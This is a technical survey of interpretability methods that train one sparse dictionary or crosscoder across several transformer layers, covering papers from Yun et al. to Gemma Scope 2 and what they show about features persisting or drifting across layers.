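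The method is better suited to following features than to counting how many persist. Training favors latents that predict the next layer's latents, so a feature that the next layer discards is less likely to get one. A strong successor can also be a different feature. In one chain, a latent for speech led to separate latents for what someone said and who said it. The researchers averaged their scores over five seeds, but every seed could score high without finding the same latents as the others, so these dictionaries also need a same-layer baseline.

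## Training one dictionary on several layers

Training a single dictionary on several layers avoids having to match latents from separate dictionaries afterwards. It is also a strict test of whether features keep the same direction, because each latent uses one encoder direction and one decoder direction at every layer. If features do keep their directions, the dictionary should reconstruct every layer well, and a latent should be active at every layer where its feature is present. A latent stops detecting its feature if the feature's direction changes too much.

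How far a feature's direction can drift before its latent turns off depends on the SAE's cutoff. Suppose a feature has strength 10, and a top-k SAE keeps only the latents with activations of at least 7.5 on that token. If the feature's cosine with its starting direction is multiplied by 0.89 at each layer, as Gangloff measured for concept vectors, the latent's activations over four layers are 10, 8.9, 7.9 and 7.0. The latent is active at the first three layers and off at the fourth, so the feature can seem to end suddenly even though its direction drifted gradually and its strength stayed the same.

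### An early version from 2021

The idea predates the recent work on SAEs. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, seem to have been the first to try it with features that nobody had labelled in advance. They learned one set of directions for the activations of all the layers of a 12-layer BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words. Their method, sparse coding, has no encoder, so it searches separately for the best few non-negative strengths for each activation.

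The researchers averaged a direction's 1,000 largest strengths at each layer to see where it mattered. The curves were smooth, and the researchers concluded that a strong early feature lasts to the final layer while later features gradually dilute it. But the 1,000 strongest tokens can differ from layer to layer, so a smooth curve doesn't show that a direction stays active on any one token.

One of their examples also shows the same direction responding to different inputs at different layers. At layer 0, it was active on the word "left" in all its senses. By layer 4, its strongest activations were all on the verb, and activation strength alone could distinguish the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

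### The multi-layer SAE

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, applied the idea to modern SAEs. They mainly studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They recorded each token's residual stream after every layer and trained one top-k SAE on all of these vectors, treating each as a separate example. The SAE had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, with 32 active per vector. Training used a billion tokens and took about as much compute as training a separate SAE for each layer.

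The norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so an ordinary squared error would have given the later layers more weight in training the SAE. Lawson and colleagues standardized the vectors and minimized the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the input.

The multi-layer SAEs left 8 to 11% of the variance unexplained. Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's next-token loss by 0.40 to 0.57 on average. For the three smallest models, the researchers also trained single-layer SAEs with the same settings. Each single-layer SAE did best on its own layer, and the multi-layer SAE did about as well on each layer as the SAE trained on that layer alone. The comparison leaves out the last layer, which mostly holds the next-token prediction.

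Good reconstruction is weak evidence that layers share features. The dictionary for Pythia-70m had 32,768 latents for six layers, so even if no latent were useful at more than one layer, each layer could have more than 5,000 of its own, or about ten per dimension of the residual stream. A better test is whether individual latents are active at several layers.

### Measuring how many layers a latent spans

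Across 10 million tokens, most latents were active at many layers. On a single prompt, far more of them were active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token. Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on through the later ones.

To measure this, they turned the activations of latent $j$ on token $t$ into a distribution over layers:

$$p_{j,t}(\ell)=\frac{z_j(h_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'}z_j(h_{t,\ell'})}.$$

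Here $z_j(h_{t,\ell})$ is the strength of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$. For a single token, the variance of this distribution over layers is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. Pooling the distributions over all the tokens that activate the latent gives a second variance, which also includes differences between tokens. The ratio of the average single-token variance to the pooled variance is low if the latent is active over a narrow range of layers on each token, but that range varies between tokens.

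Three imaginary latents, each equally strong wherever it is active, show how the ratio behaves.

| Layers active on token 1 | Layers active on token 2 | Average variance on one token | Pooled variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the real dictionaries, the ratio was around 1 to 10%. The pooled variance of a typical latent was 54 to 88% of the variance over all latents together, so most latents were active across much of the network.

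The ratio is harder to interpret in deep models. If activity is spread evenly over 24 layers, the total variance is $(24^2-1)/12\approx48$. Suppose one latent's pooled variance is 70% of that, or about 34. A ratio of 1% then gives a single-token variance of 0.34, close to that of a latent active at two neighbouring layers. A ratio of 10% gives 3.4, slightly more than the variance for a run of six layers. In the six-layer Pythia-70m, by the same calculation, even a ratio of 10% gives less than the variance for two layers. The ratios are therefore strong evidence for "one layer at a time" only in the small models. In the larger ones, they are also consistent with a mixture of many single-layer latents and a few that stay active across many layers.

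Larger models had larger pooled variances, and their activations at neighbouring layers were more similar, as one would expect if each layer changes the residual stream less. But the pooled variance does not measure how many layers a latent stays active for on a single token. The trend also depends on the measure, since Lawson and colleagues found that the share of a model's layers where a latent was active on at least 0.1% of tokens did not rise with model size.

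They then tested whether a change of coordinates between layers was keeping latents from spanning more of them. They passed each layer's activations through the tuned lens before encoding and reversed the transformation after decoding. If coordinates were the cause, they expected latents to span more layers. On single prompts the increase was modest, and the pooled variance fell to about 40% of the total. The single-token ratio rose, but the fall in pooled variance would have raised it anyway, because pooled variance is its denominator.

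This is only weak evidence against drift, because a lens trained to match the model's output doesn't have to align features that don't affect the next token.

### Do the features end, or do they turn away?

The result could mean that the model uses many features briefly and then erases or overwrites them. It could also mean that the features last but their directions drift, as concept vectors do, so a latent with a fixed direction stops detecting them. Lawson and colleagues regard drift as a significant obstacle, but their data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

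Drift alone doesn't explain why a latent activates at different layers on different tokens. If a feature's direction rotates at the same rate in every text, it should line up with the latent at the same layer each time. The model may compute a short-lived feature at different depths in different texts, perhaps because attention finds the relevant word sooner in some than in others. Another possibility is that a different feature has rotated into line with the latent by the later layer, so that the latent means one thing at layer 5 and another at layer 15. Reading the texts that activate the latent separately for each layer, as Yun and colleagues did for "left", would help show which is happening.

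If features drift enough to need a new latent every few layers, the dictionary should contain families of latents that have similar directions and are active at successive layers. Lawson and colleagues looked for such families by computing the cosine between every pair of decoder directions. They compared the results with those for random vectors and for noisy copies of a smaller set of vectors, one copy per layer. The real cosines were much closer to those of the random vectors. On average, the cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was only 0.28 in Pythia-70m and 0.18 in Pythia-1.4b.

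This is evidence against features drifting slowly and being represented by a chain of near-duplicate latents, but it doesn't rule out drift. Two perpendicular latents can represent a feature whose direction rotates by 90°, with both active halfway through the rotation.

Other evidence suggests that much of the stream's content persists across layers. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used a fitted matrix and a constant to predict the stream at one layer from the stream several layers earlier. In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, this explained much of the variance, though less when the layers were farther apart. They then trained SAEs only on what the prediction missed. When they replaced the stream at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with reconstructions computed from the original activations, these SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs did, although they reconstructed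 less of the variance.

If features persisted across layers while their directions drifted, a matrix would be able to predict most of the variance in one layer's activations from another's, because a matrix can rotate directions. But a few large directions can account for most of that variance, and features that exist in only a few layers may be in the part the matrix doesn't predict.

To test this directly, a researcher could choose tokens on which a latent is active at layer 10 but not at layer 12. The researcher would use other text to fit a rotation that maps the layer 12 stream back to layer 10, then apply it to the chosen tokens' layer 12 activations and run the same SAE. If the latent is active again, the feature has drifted. McCann used this method to transfer SAEs between separately trained models, where one rotation raised the explained variance from below zero to within 0.025 of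 the original.

If the latent stays off, the feature may have disappeared, or it may have moved in a way that other features did not. If the feature is still there, a linear classifier at layer 12 that predicts whether the latent was active at layer 10 would find it. The classifier could also succeed by using related information, so the last step is to remove the classifier's direction at layer 12 and check whether the effect on the model's output resembles that of removing the latent at layer 10.

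### Grouping similar layers

If features last for only a few layers, or drift too far over many, it makes sense to share a dictionary only between neighbouring layers. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between activations at every pair of layers and repeatedly merged the most similar groups of layers. They used the fewest groups that kept the largest angle within each group, averaged over groups, below 36°. They gave the last layer its own SAE because its reconstruction error followed a different pattern.

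Grouping layers by angle gave 6 groups for the 12-layer Pythia-160M, 9 for the 24-layer Pythia-410M and 6 for the 16-layer Pythia-1B. Training one SAE per group saved 43 to 54% of the computation, including the computation for running the model, and left about 1.5 percentage points more of the variance unexplained than separate SAEs. Scores for how well a language model could explain the latents barely changed. With the same amount of computation, training a smaller SAE at every layer gave slightly worse reconstructions and did more damage to the model's predictions. Evenly spaced groups did nearly as well as the ones based on angles, and did better on one measure in Pythia-160M.

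A single SAE for all the layers except the last performed worst, which seems to conflict with Lawson and colleagues' results. It may have done worse partly because it had too little data from each layer. Ghilardi and colleagues gave every SAE a billion activations in total, so an SAE for 23 layers saw only about 43 million from each. Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE saw a billion from each layer and had four times as many latents for each dimension of the residual stream.

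Grouping layers suits someone who needs usable dictionaries for a whole model and can tolerate a small loss of accuracy. In a bad group, the error rises sharply at some layers, so the error needs checking at each layer. The angle between whole activations may not reveal this problem, because activations share a large component across all texts.

### Reusing a neighbour's SAE

Applying one layer's SAE to an adjacent layer without further training takes even less compute. The same group tested this on Pythia-160M in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024). The SAEs worked partially on adjacent layers, and better on the layer before their own than on the layer after. The researchers consider this method too unreliable for practical use.

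*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reports that an SAE from layer 8 of GPT-2 small reconstructed activations less accurately at other layers. It left 14% of the variance unexplained at layer 8, 30% at layer 7 and 25% at layer 9. The figure was 77% at layer 4 and 138% at layer 10, where predicting the average activation for every token would have been more accurate.

Some latents also became active on almost every token. One was active on 1 to 3% of tokens at layer 8 and on 84 to 99% at layer 10. A change in the residual stream's mean could cause this even if no feature had changed direction, so it makes sense to correct for each layer's mean before attributing the change to drift.

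Ghilardi and colleagues initialized each SAE with the weights of one trained on a neighbouring layer. After 100 million tokens of further training, these SAEs roughly matched ones trained from scratch on a billion. Starting from the later layer worked slightly better than starting from the earlier one, but SAEs initialized from the last layer learned noticeably different features.

Many latents, especially the easily interpretable ones, kept their index and meaning after fine-tuning. This makes SAEs at successive layers easy to compare, but their similarity is poor evidence that the model itself preserves features, since training may not have moved a latent far from its starting point. Fine-tuning is therefore better suited to covering many layers with little compute than to measuring how many features persist.

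### Choosing one layer for each token

RouteSAE, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, shares one top-k SAE between layers but shows it only one layer per token. A small router adds up the stream vectors $h_i$ from all the candidate layers and computes a probability for each layer:

$$p=\text{softmax}\Big(W_r\sum_i h_i\Big).$$

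In RouteSAE, a router assigns a probability to each layer. The SAE receives the activation from the most probable layer, multiplied by that probability so that training can adjust the router. The researchers used the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared RouteSAE with an SAE trained on layer 11 alone. With 64 active latents, RouteSAE found 22.5% more interpretable features, and they scored 22.3% higher for interpretability. Choosing layers at random sometimes produced even more features, so some of the gain comes from training on several layers. RouteSAE also found far more interpretable features than a crosscoder did, but the researchers warn that their crosscoder implementation and its activation threshold may have understated the crosscoder's performance.

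They also reported that RouteSAE disturbed the model's predictions less than the single-layer SAE. A later comparison on the same model doesn't confirm this. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, found that RouteSAE raised the next-token loss by 0.11 and the single-layer SAE by 0.10.

Their own method uses gradients to choose the layer that contributes most to predicting the next token. Its reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20, so the model predicted better with them than with its real activations. The researchers attribute this to the SAE removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. However, the method chooses the layer using the correct next token, which isn't available to the model, and this may explain some of the improvement.

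Routing suits a broad search for features whose layer is unknown. It can't show whether a feature persists across layers, because the SAE receives activations from only one layer for each token. If the router almost always picks the same layer, it has failed, because the result is effectively an ordinary single-layer SAE.

### Staircase SAEs

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) introduces Staircase SAEs, which let later layers reuse earlier latents without forcing them to. The latents are divided into equal chunks. The SAE at the first position in the model uses the first chunk, the SAE at the next position uses the first two, and so on. Each chunk has the same encoder and decoder weights in every SAE that uses it. Each position has its own biases, so a layer can centre its activations separately and switch off an unhelpful latent with a very negative bias. Apart from these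 biases, the whole set has no more parameters than separate SAEs with one chunk each.

Most tests of the staircase used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters. At a given layer, 55 to 75% of the active latents came from earlier chunks. For the same number of parameters, the staircase preserved the model's predictions better than separate SAEs or one dictionary shared by all layers.

The SCALAR benchmark measures how many connections between the latents at two positions matter. It ranks the connections by importance, keeps only the strongest $n$, and measures how far the model's output moves from the original. The absolute score is the area under the curve of this change plotted against $n$, and the relative score divides that area by the number of possible connections. Lower scores are better on both measures.

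Staircase SAEs beat ordinary top-k SAEs on the relative score by 60% across MLP blocks and by 63% across whole layers. But the staircase has more latents at each position, which gives it twice as many possible connections across MLP blocks and 2 to 20 times as many across whole layers. So a tie on the absolute score counts as a relative improvement of at least 50%. Across the last layer, the staircase's relative score was 89% better even though its absolute score was 2.3 times worse.

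Fillingham and colleagues divide by the number of connections because the absolute score can favour small, densely connected dictionaries. However, they measured both curves only up to 262,144 connections. That covers every connection in the ordinary SAEs but as little as a twentieth of those in the staircase SAEs. On the absolute score, staircase SAEs were 19% better across MLP blocks, entirely because of the first block, and 29% worse across whole layers. In GPT-2 small, they were 39% better on the relative score and 23% worse on the absolute one. So there is little evidence that staircase SAEs give simpler circuits, although people who compared 1,000 latents from each kind of SAE found them equally interpretable.

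The design is still useful for following features through a model, because a reused latent keeps its index and direction, and no layer has to use it. However, a latent's chunk doesn't show where its feature first appears, since training on later layers also changes the earlier chunks. When the researchers prevented this, each layer used almost only its own chunk, so the staircase became in effect a set of separate SAEs.

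## Training a crosscoder

Unlike a multi-layer SAE, a crosscoder lets a latent have a separate direction at every layer. Each latent still has one strength per token, so a feature is identified by the inputs that activate it. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in October 2024 in a research note that they ask readers to treat as preliminary.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at one token position. The encoder reads all the layers together:

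$$z=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^\ell h_\ell+b_e\Big).$$

Each layer has its own encoder matrix $W_e^\ell$, but the contributions add up before the ReLU, so there is only one list of strengths $z$. The decoder uses this list to reconstruct every layer:

$$\hat h_\ell=b_d^\ell+\sum_i z_i d_i^\ell.$$

The vectors $d_i^1, d_i^2,\dots$ belong to the same latent but can differ in direction and length. If $d_i^\ell$ is zero, latent $i$ does not contribute to the reconstruction of layer $\ell$.

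Suppose a feature lies along $(1,0)$ at one layer, and the next layer erases it and rewrites it along $(0,1)$. When the feature has strength 2, the stream is $(2,0)$ at the first layer and $(0,2)$ at the second. A multi-layer SAE needs two latents to represent this, but a crosscoder needs only one, with decoder vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Its encoder vectors can be $(0.5,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$, so each layer contributes 1 and the latent's strength is $1+1=2$.

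The encoder vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$ would work equally well here, although the latent would then ignore the second layer. A latent's decoder norms therefore don't show which layers it depends on, so researchers measure functional coherence separately.

Training minimizes

$$\sum_\ell\|h_\ell-\hat h_\ell\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\sum_\ell\|d_i^\ell\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over layers. The second is a sparsity penalty that multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of its decoder vectors' lengths. A crosscoder can't fix its decoder vectors at length one, as SAEs usually do, because their lengths show which layers a latent is present in. Multiplying by the lengths also prevents rescaling alone from lowering the penalty, since halving $z_i$ and doubling every $d_i^\ell$ leaves it unchanged.

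### Why the penalty adds up the norms

The product $z_i\|d_i^\ell\|$ is the length of the vector that latent $i$ adds at layer $\ell$. A single-layer SAE's loss would include the same penalty for the same contribution, so the crosscoder's loss can be compared with the total loss of a set of single-layer SAEs.

Lindsey and colleagues considered weighting each latent's sparsity penalty by the joint norm of its decoder vectors, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell\|d_i^\ell\|^2}$, instead of the sum of their norms. For a latent whose decoder vector has norm 1 at each of 18 layers, the sum is 18 but the joint norm is only 4.2. The joint norm would greatly reduce the penalty on latents spread over many layers, which alone would make the crosscoder's loss look better than that of separate SAEs.

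The joint norm also makes it harder to find features that belong to one layer. If a latent with length 1 at one layer gains a small length $\varepsilon$ at another, the sum of the lengths rises by $\varepsilon$, but the joint norm rises by only about $\varepsilon^2/2$. With the joint norm, even a tiny improvement in reconstruction outweighs the extra penalty, so latents rarely have a length of exactly zero at a layer.

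Delisle and Tan saw this effect in crosscoders trained on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. They counted a latent as specific to one layer if the other layer had less than a tenth of its total decoder length. The joint penalty produced no such latents. With the summed penalty, their share fell from 28% when about 2,700 latents were active per token to 1% when 63 were active. When both inputs were copies of the same layer, neither penalty produced any, as expected.

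Some later crosscoders, such as those in *fmxcoders* (2026), limit the number of active latents directly instead of using a penalty. Delisle and Tan's top-k crosscoders, which also do this, had no latents specific to one layer. Finding no such latents in a top-k crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that the model has no layer-specific features.

The joint norm has one advantage, a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues used the summed version in all their experiments.

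### Why each layer is normalized first

As with multi-layer SAEs, the stream's growing norm would give later layers too much weight in the loss. If one layer's activations are twice as long as another's, the same relative error produces four times the squared error there, while the sparsity penalty only doubles. Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer's activations separately before training so that all layers contribute comparably to the loss. This doesn't change any cosines, because each layer's activations are all multiplied by the same number.

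Normalizing the activations at each layer changes how to interpret the decoder norms, which become relative to the typical activation at that layer. With the 1.74-fold growth that Oskin measured over three layers, the normalized length of a vector that the skip connection carried unchanged would shrink to $1/1.74\approx57\%$ of its initial value. A latent can therefore seem to fade just because the rest of the residual stream has grown.

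Rescaling also doesn't solve the problem of massive activations. In Delisle and Tan's crosscoders, only about 3% of the 50 latents that mattered most for reconstruction reappeared with a different seed, whether the two layers had a shared output scale or separate ones. This rose to 93% when the dictionary no longer had to reconstruct each layer's dominant direction. The proportion of all latents that reappeared stayed at about 72%, and the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction fell from 35% to 27%.

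### Features that several layers build together

One reason to train on several layers jointly is that a model may compute a feature in more than one layer. If the second of two successive layers barely responds to the first one's output, the residual stream after both is close to $h+F_1(h)+F_2(h)$, which a single layer of twice the width could compute. Lindsey and colleagues describe such layers as almost parallel branches. A model with more layers than a computation has steps could plausibly split one step between two layers. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition, because features then overlap across the neurons of several layers instead of within one.

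Suppose each of two layers has one relevant neuron. Feature A activates both neurons, feature B only the first, and feature C only the second. An SAE trained on the first layer's output can't distinguish A from B, and one trained on the second layer's output can't distinguish A from C. The combined outputs are $(1,1)$ for A, $(1,0)$ for B and $(0,1)$ for C. A dictionary trained jointly on both layers can separate these three directions as long as B and C are rarely active together, because together they also produce $(1,1)$.

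This is mainly a problem for dictionaries trained on the outputs of individual layers. The residual stream after the second layer contains both outputs, so an SAE trained there could also separate the features if the two neurons write in different directions. A feature that two layers build together grows in the residual stream over those layers, but it would look much the same if the first layer produced the whole feature and the second amplified it. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish features that persist across layers from features that several layers form jointly. They found no published limit on how many features a model can store jointly across layers, since existing limits apply to one layer at a time.

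### Features that persist

The other reason to train jointly is to avoid counting a persistent feature again at every layer. In Lindsey and colleagues' hypothetical circuit, separate SAEs would learn 13 latents for three features.

A diagram of how these latents affect each other has 14 arrows. Ten only show a feature causing itself one layer later. The other four show two of the features contributing to the third, which the MLPs of two successive layers compute. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, and its diagram would have two arrows.

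Such a short diagram requires latents that read from one layer and write to later ones. Suppose a latent that reads at layer 1 writes to layer 10, where its output affects the strength of another latent that reads there. A researcher can then attribute the effect directly to layer 1, without tracing it through eight copies of the same feature in between.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal account probably differs from what the model does. For example, if the layers in between keep rewriting the feature in new directions, the diagram omits those changes. Damaging layer 5 could then break the circuit even though the diagram shows nothing happening there.

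### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

To test whether real models have this shared structure, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They used the same sparsity coefficient for all the dictionaries and chose the best number of latents and training steps for each compute budget.

A crosscoder latent has an encoder and a decoder vector at each of the 18 layers, so it takes as much compute to train as 18 SAE latents. A crosscoder with 10,000 latents therefore takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, or 180,000 SAE latents in total.

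With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. *Crosscoder*, a set of reading notes on the research, reports an eightfold saving in latents. The two figures are consistent, because a dictionary with an eighth as many latents, each requiring 18 times as much compute, needs $18/8\approx2.3$ times the compute for the same number of training steps.

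If the layers shared no features, the crosscoder would need as many latents as all the SAEs together, and 18 times the compute. If every feature were present at all 18 layers, the crosscoder and the SAEs would need the same amount of compute. A factor of two is much closer to the second case, so the layers have a lot in common. However, the experiment can't show whether the layers share the same features or have different features that tend to occur together.

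The loss measures how sparsely latents can describe each layer, because a latent adds to the penalty at every layer where it has a decoder vector. To measure sparsity across the whole model, it makes more sense to count each active crosscoder latent once and compare the total with the number of active latents in all 18 SAEs. On this measure, Lindsey and colleagues found a large advantage for crosscoders, which the reading notes give as 15 to 40 times fewer active latents. Replacing one latent per layer with a single latent can reduce the count by at most a factor of 18, so merging persistent features can't fully explain the higher figures.

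In theory, training separate SAEs and grouping latents with similar activations could give the same short description. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random, and the large disagreements between seeds support this. A crosscoder does the grouping during training, but Delisle and Tan's results show that it doesn't eliminate seed dependence.

### Limits of a shared strength

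A crosscoder latent contributes $z_i d_i^\ell$ at layer $\ell$, so the ratio of its contributions at any two layers is the same on every token. This is a serious restriction if a model computes the same feature at different depths in different texts. For example, a model might recognize a name at layer 3 in one sentence and at layer 9 in another. The feature should then be present at layer 5 in the first sentence but not in the second, which no single latent can reproduce. The crosscoder must either use two latents or have a larger error. Lawson and colleagues found that latents in their multi-layer SAEs were often active at different layers on different tokens, so such cases may be common.

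A crosscoder can also have a low overall loss but reconstruct particular layers poorly. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a crosscoder trained at 17 points in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The researchers scored its reconstructions on a scale where 0 is as bad as switching off a layer's MLP and 1 is as good as the original model. The average score was above 0.9 for the first layer but only 0.13 for the last. The crosscoder was small, with 1,536 latents for a stream of 768 dimensions, so a larger one might do better. Before claiming that a latent lasts until the final layer, researchers should check that the crosscoder reconstructs that layer well.

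The same research shows that a list of latents can leave much of a model's computation unexplained. For each token and each MLP neuron, the researchers found the latent that contributed most to the neuron's input. On average, it accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions. When they kept only this latent at each neuron in the second layer, the model retained 10% of the performance the full reconstruction had recovered.

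Adding a moderate penalty on the contributions of all the other latents raised the share of performance retained to 63%. A crosscoder can therefore learn latents that interact less, but the ordinary loss does not encourage this. It rewards accurate reconstructions at each layer, whether or not the latents show how the model computes one layer's activations from the previous layer's.

### How far latents spread

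Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 random latents over the 18 layers. Most latents' norms peaked at one layer and fell on both sides. Some fell suddenly, as one would expect of features that exist at only a few layers. More often the decline was gradual, and many latents kept a substantial norm at most or all layers.

The gradual rise before the peak is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but Lindsey and colleagues note that it could also occur if one layer produces a feature and later layers amplify it. Only an analysis of the circuits could distinguish the two. The decline after the peak is also ambiguous, because normalization makes a constant vector seem to fade as the residual stream grows.

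In another experiment, the researchers trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes. They looked for groups of layers that tended to have large decoder norms for the same latents. One group covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the late layers. The middle layers formed two groups, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. The division into early, middle and late layers roughly matches the three blocks Gangloff found in concept vectors, although the researchers chose the number of groups in advance.

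### How far directions drift

Because each latent has its own direction at every layer, a crosscoder can measure the drift of individual latents, which concept vectors can't.

Lindsey and colleagues found that latents' decoder directions drifted across layers even where the decoder norm stayed high, though most directions remained much more stable than chance. One latent's direction changed over about as many layers as its norm took to fade. Another kept a fairly stable direction wherever it was strong, and a third lasted through the whole network while its direction changed rapidly.

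A latent's directions can be more stable across layers than chance and still differ greatly. In a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so even a cosine of 0.2 is well above chance. The finding that directions change where the latent remains strong is more informative, because the skip connection alone would leave them fixed.

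To see what MLPs contribute to this drift, the researchers trained a crosscoder on the stream just before an MLP and on the MLP's output. The encoder took only the stream as input, and the decoder reconstructed both. The latents fell into three clear groups, depending on whether their decoder norm was almost entirely in the stream, almost entirely in the MLP's output, or divided between the two.

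The latents found only in the output represent features that the MLP computes. They were often more abstract than the latents that contributed to them. For example, one was active on words that express uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs each detected one of those words in a particular context.

The shared latents are more relevant to drift. If an MLP only amplified a feature, the latent's two decoder vectors would point the same way. Lindsey and colleagues looked at latents with 30 to 70% of their norm in the MLP's output and found that the two vectors had a positive but fairly low correlation on average, with a lot of variation. This led them to suspect that MLPs often rewrite a feature along a new direction.

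Some of this drift may also come from the crosscoder merging two different features. Suppose one layer represents "spider", a later layer represents "eight legs", and the training text activates both on nearly the same tokens. The crosscoder can then use one latent instead of two by treating them as a single feature whose direction changes between layers. A multi-layer SAE would keep the two features apart, but it would also split a single feature whose direction really does change. Text that separates the two ideas, such as text about octopuses, would help show which has happened. If the later layer's direction is present without the earlier one's, the latent has merged two features.

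### Restricting what latents read and write

The crosscoder described so far is acausal. Every latent can read from and write to every layer, so the strength of a latent at layer 2 may depend on what the model computes at layer 17. This is fine for describing activations but misleading for explaining how the model produces them. Lindsey and colleagues also tested more restricted versions:

| Version | Reads from | Writes to | Result |
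|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers | Fewest latents for a given loss, but about twice the compute of separate SAEs |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones | 3 to 4 times as many latents as the acausal version, with slightly less compute |
| Strictly causal | One layer | Only what the model computes afterwards | Promising for circuits, with no loss comparison |
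| Local window | A few neighbouring layers | The same layers | Loss changes steadily with the size of the window |

The weakly causal version needs 3 to 4 times as many latents because each one takes input from only one layer and can't help to reconstruct earlier layers. But in an 18-layer model, an acausal latent has 36 vectors, while a weakly causal one has an average of 10.5 if the latents are spread evenly over the layers. Each latent is therefore about 3.4 times smaller, which roughly offsets the larger number of latents. Most of the remaining compute is used by the decoder. Lindsey and colleagues think that software that skips inactive latents could let this version use less compute than separate SAEs.

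Strictly causal latents can't represent what attention does, because attention brings in information from other tokens that isn't in the encoder's input. Researchers can still use these latents to model MLPs, as in cross-layer transcoders, and treat attention separately.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the loss changed almost linearly as a crosscoder's window grew from one layer to the whole model. They had hoped that a window of a few layers would capture most of the benefit with a fraction of the compute, but at equal compute, a windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller acausal one. This fits the decoder norms, which showed no typical number of layers over which features last.

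The acausal version is useful for following features through a model because it gives the shortest list of features and the most complete record of their directions. The weakly causal version is better for studying where a feature first appears, because no latent can use information from a later layer to reconstruct an earlier one.

### Gemma Scope 2

Training a crosscoder on every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, because in a straightforward implementation both the compute and the number of parameters grow with the square of the number of layers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released weakly causal crosscoders for Gemma 3 that each cover only four layers, at about 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the model's depth. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes these crosscoders, which are available for the base and instruction-tuned versions of all five model sizes,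 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They have between 64,000 and a million latents, with a target of 50 or 150 active per token. The release also includes cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models.

A crosscoder trained on four layers can find features that last over much of a network, but it can't show how their directions change between those layers. In the largest model, the crosscoder covers layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, which are 9 to 15 layers apart. If a direction's cosine between adjacent layers were 0.89, its cosine over those gaps would fall to between 0.17 and 0.35. The crosscoder couldn't show whether the direction had turned gradually or all at once, or which layer between 16 and 31 had produced a new feature. The smallest model is better suited to studying drift because its gaps are only three or four layers.

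To save compute, McDougall and colleagues built the initial crosscoders from SAEs they had already trained on single layers. Simply combining the SAEs produced many latents for the same concept at different layers. So they started from the earliest layer, and whenever they selected a latent, they excluded the most similar latent in each later SAE. They measured similarity with the decoder-to-encoder product. They then trained the crosscoders, lowering the number of active latents from a high starting value over 50,000 steps.

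McDougall and colleagues show a crosscoder whose decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their starting values. They take this as a sign that single-layer latents are a good approximation to what a crosscoder needs. It also means that which features appear to persist in the crosscoder may depend on the initial selection of latents. If the product wrongly matched two latents, one of them was missing from the start, and training may not have recovered it.

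For each model, the release includes one crosscoder configuration trained with different random seeds, so researchers can check whether a latent reappears in other runs before drawing conclusions from it. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem how to match persistent features between adjacent layers and what multi-layer dictionaries can add to this.

### Models with several residual streams

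Crosscoders can also compare parts of a model that run in parallel, such as the multiple residual streams that hyper-connections use in place of a single one. At each layer, learned weights combine the streams into one input, distribute the layer's output among them, and mix the streams.

In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied a 12-layer model with four streams and about 120 million parameters. They trained a separate crosscoder at each of six layers, giving every latent a direction in each of that layer's four streams. Each crosscoder therefore compares streams within one layer rather than different layers. The researchers assigned each latent to the stream where its decoder vector was longest.

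Most latents belonged to one stream in the earliest layers and to a different one from layer 4 onwards. The second stream also supplied most of the input to later layers, received most of their output and grew much larger than the others. The model has four streams but seems to use mostly one.

The crosscoder evidence is weaker than it looks, because activations with larger norms need decoder vectors with larger norms. Unless each stream is normalized first, the stream with the largest activations will tend to be assigned the most latents, even if all four streams contain the same features. Assigning each latent to a single stream also hides how evenly its norm is spread, since a latent with 30% of its norm in one stream and slightly less in each of the others counts entirely towards the first.

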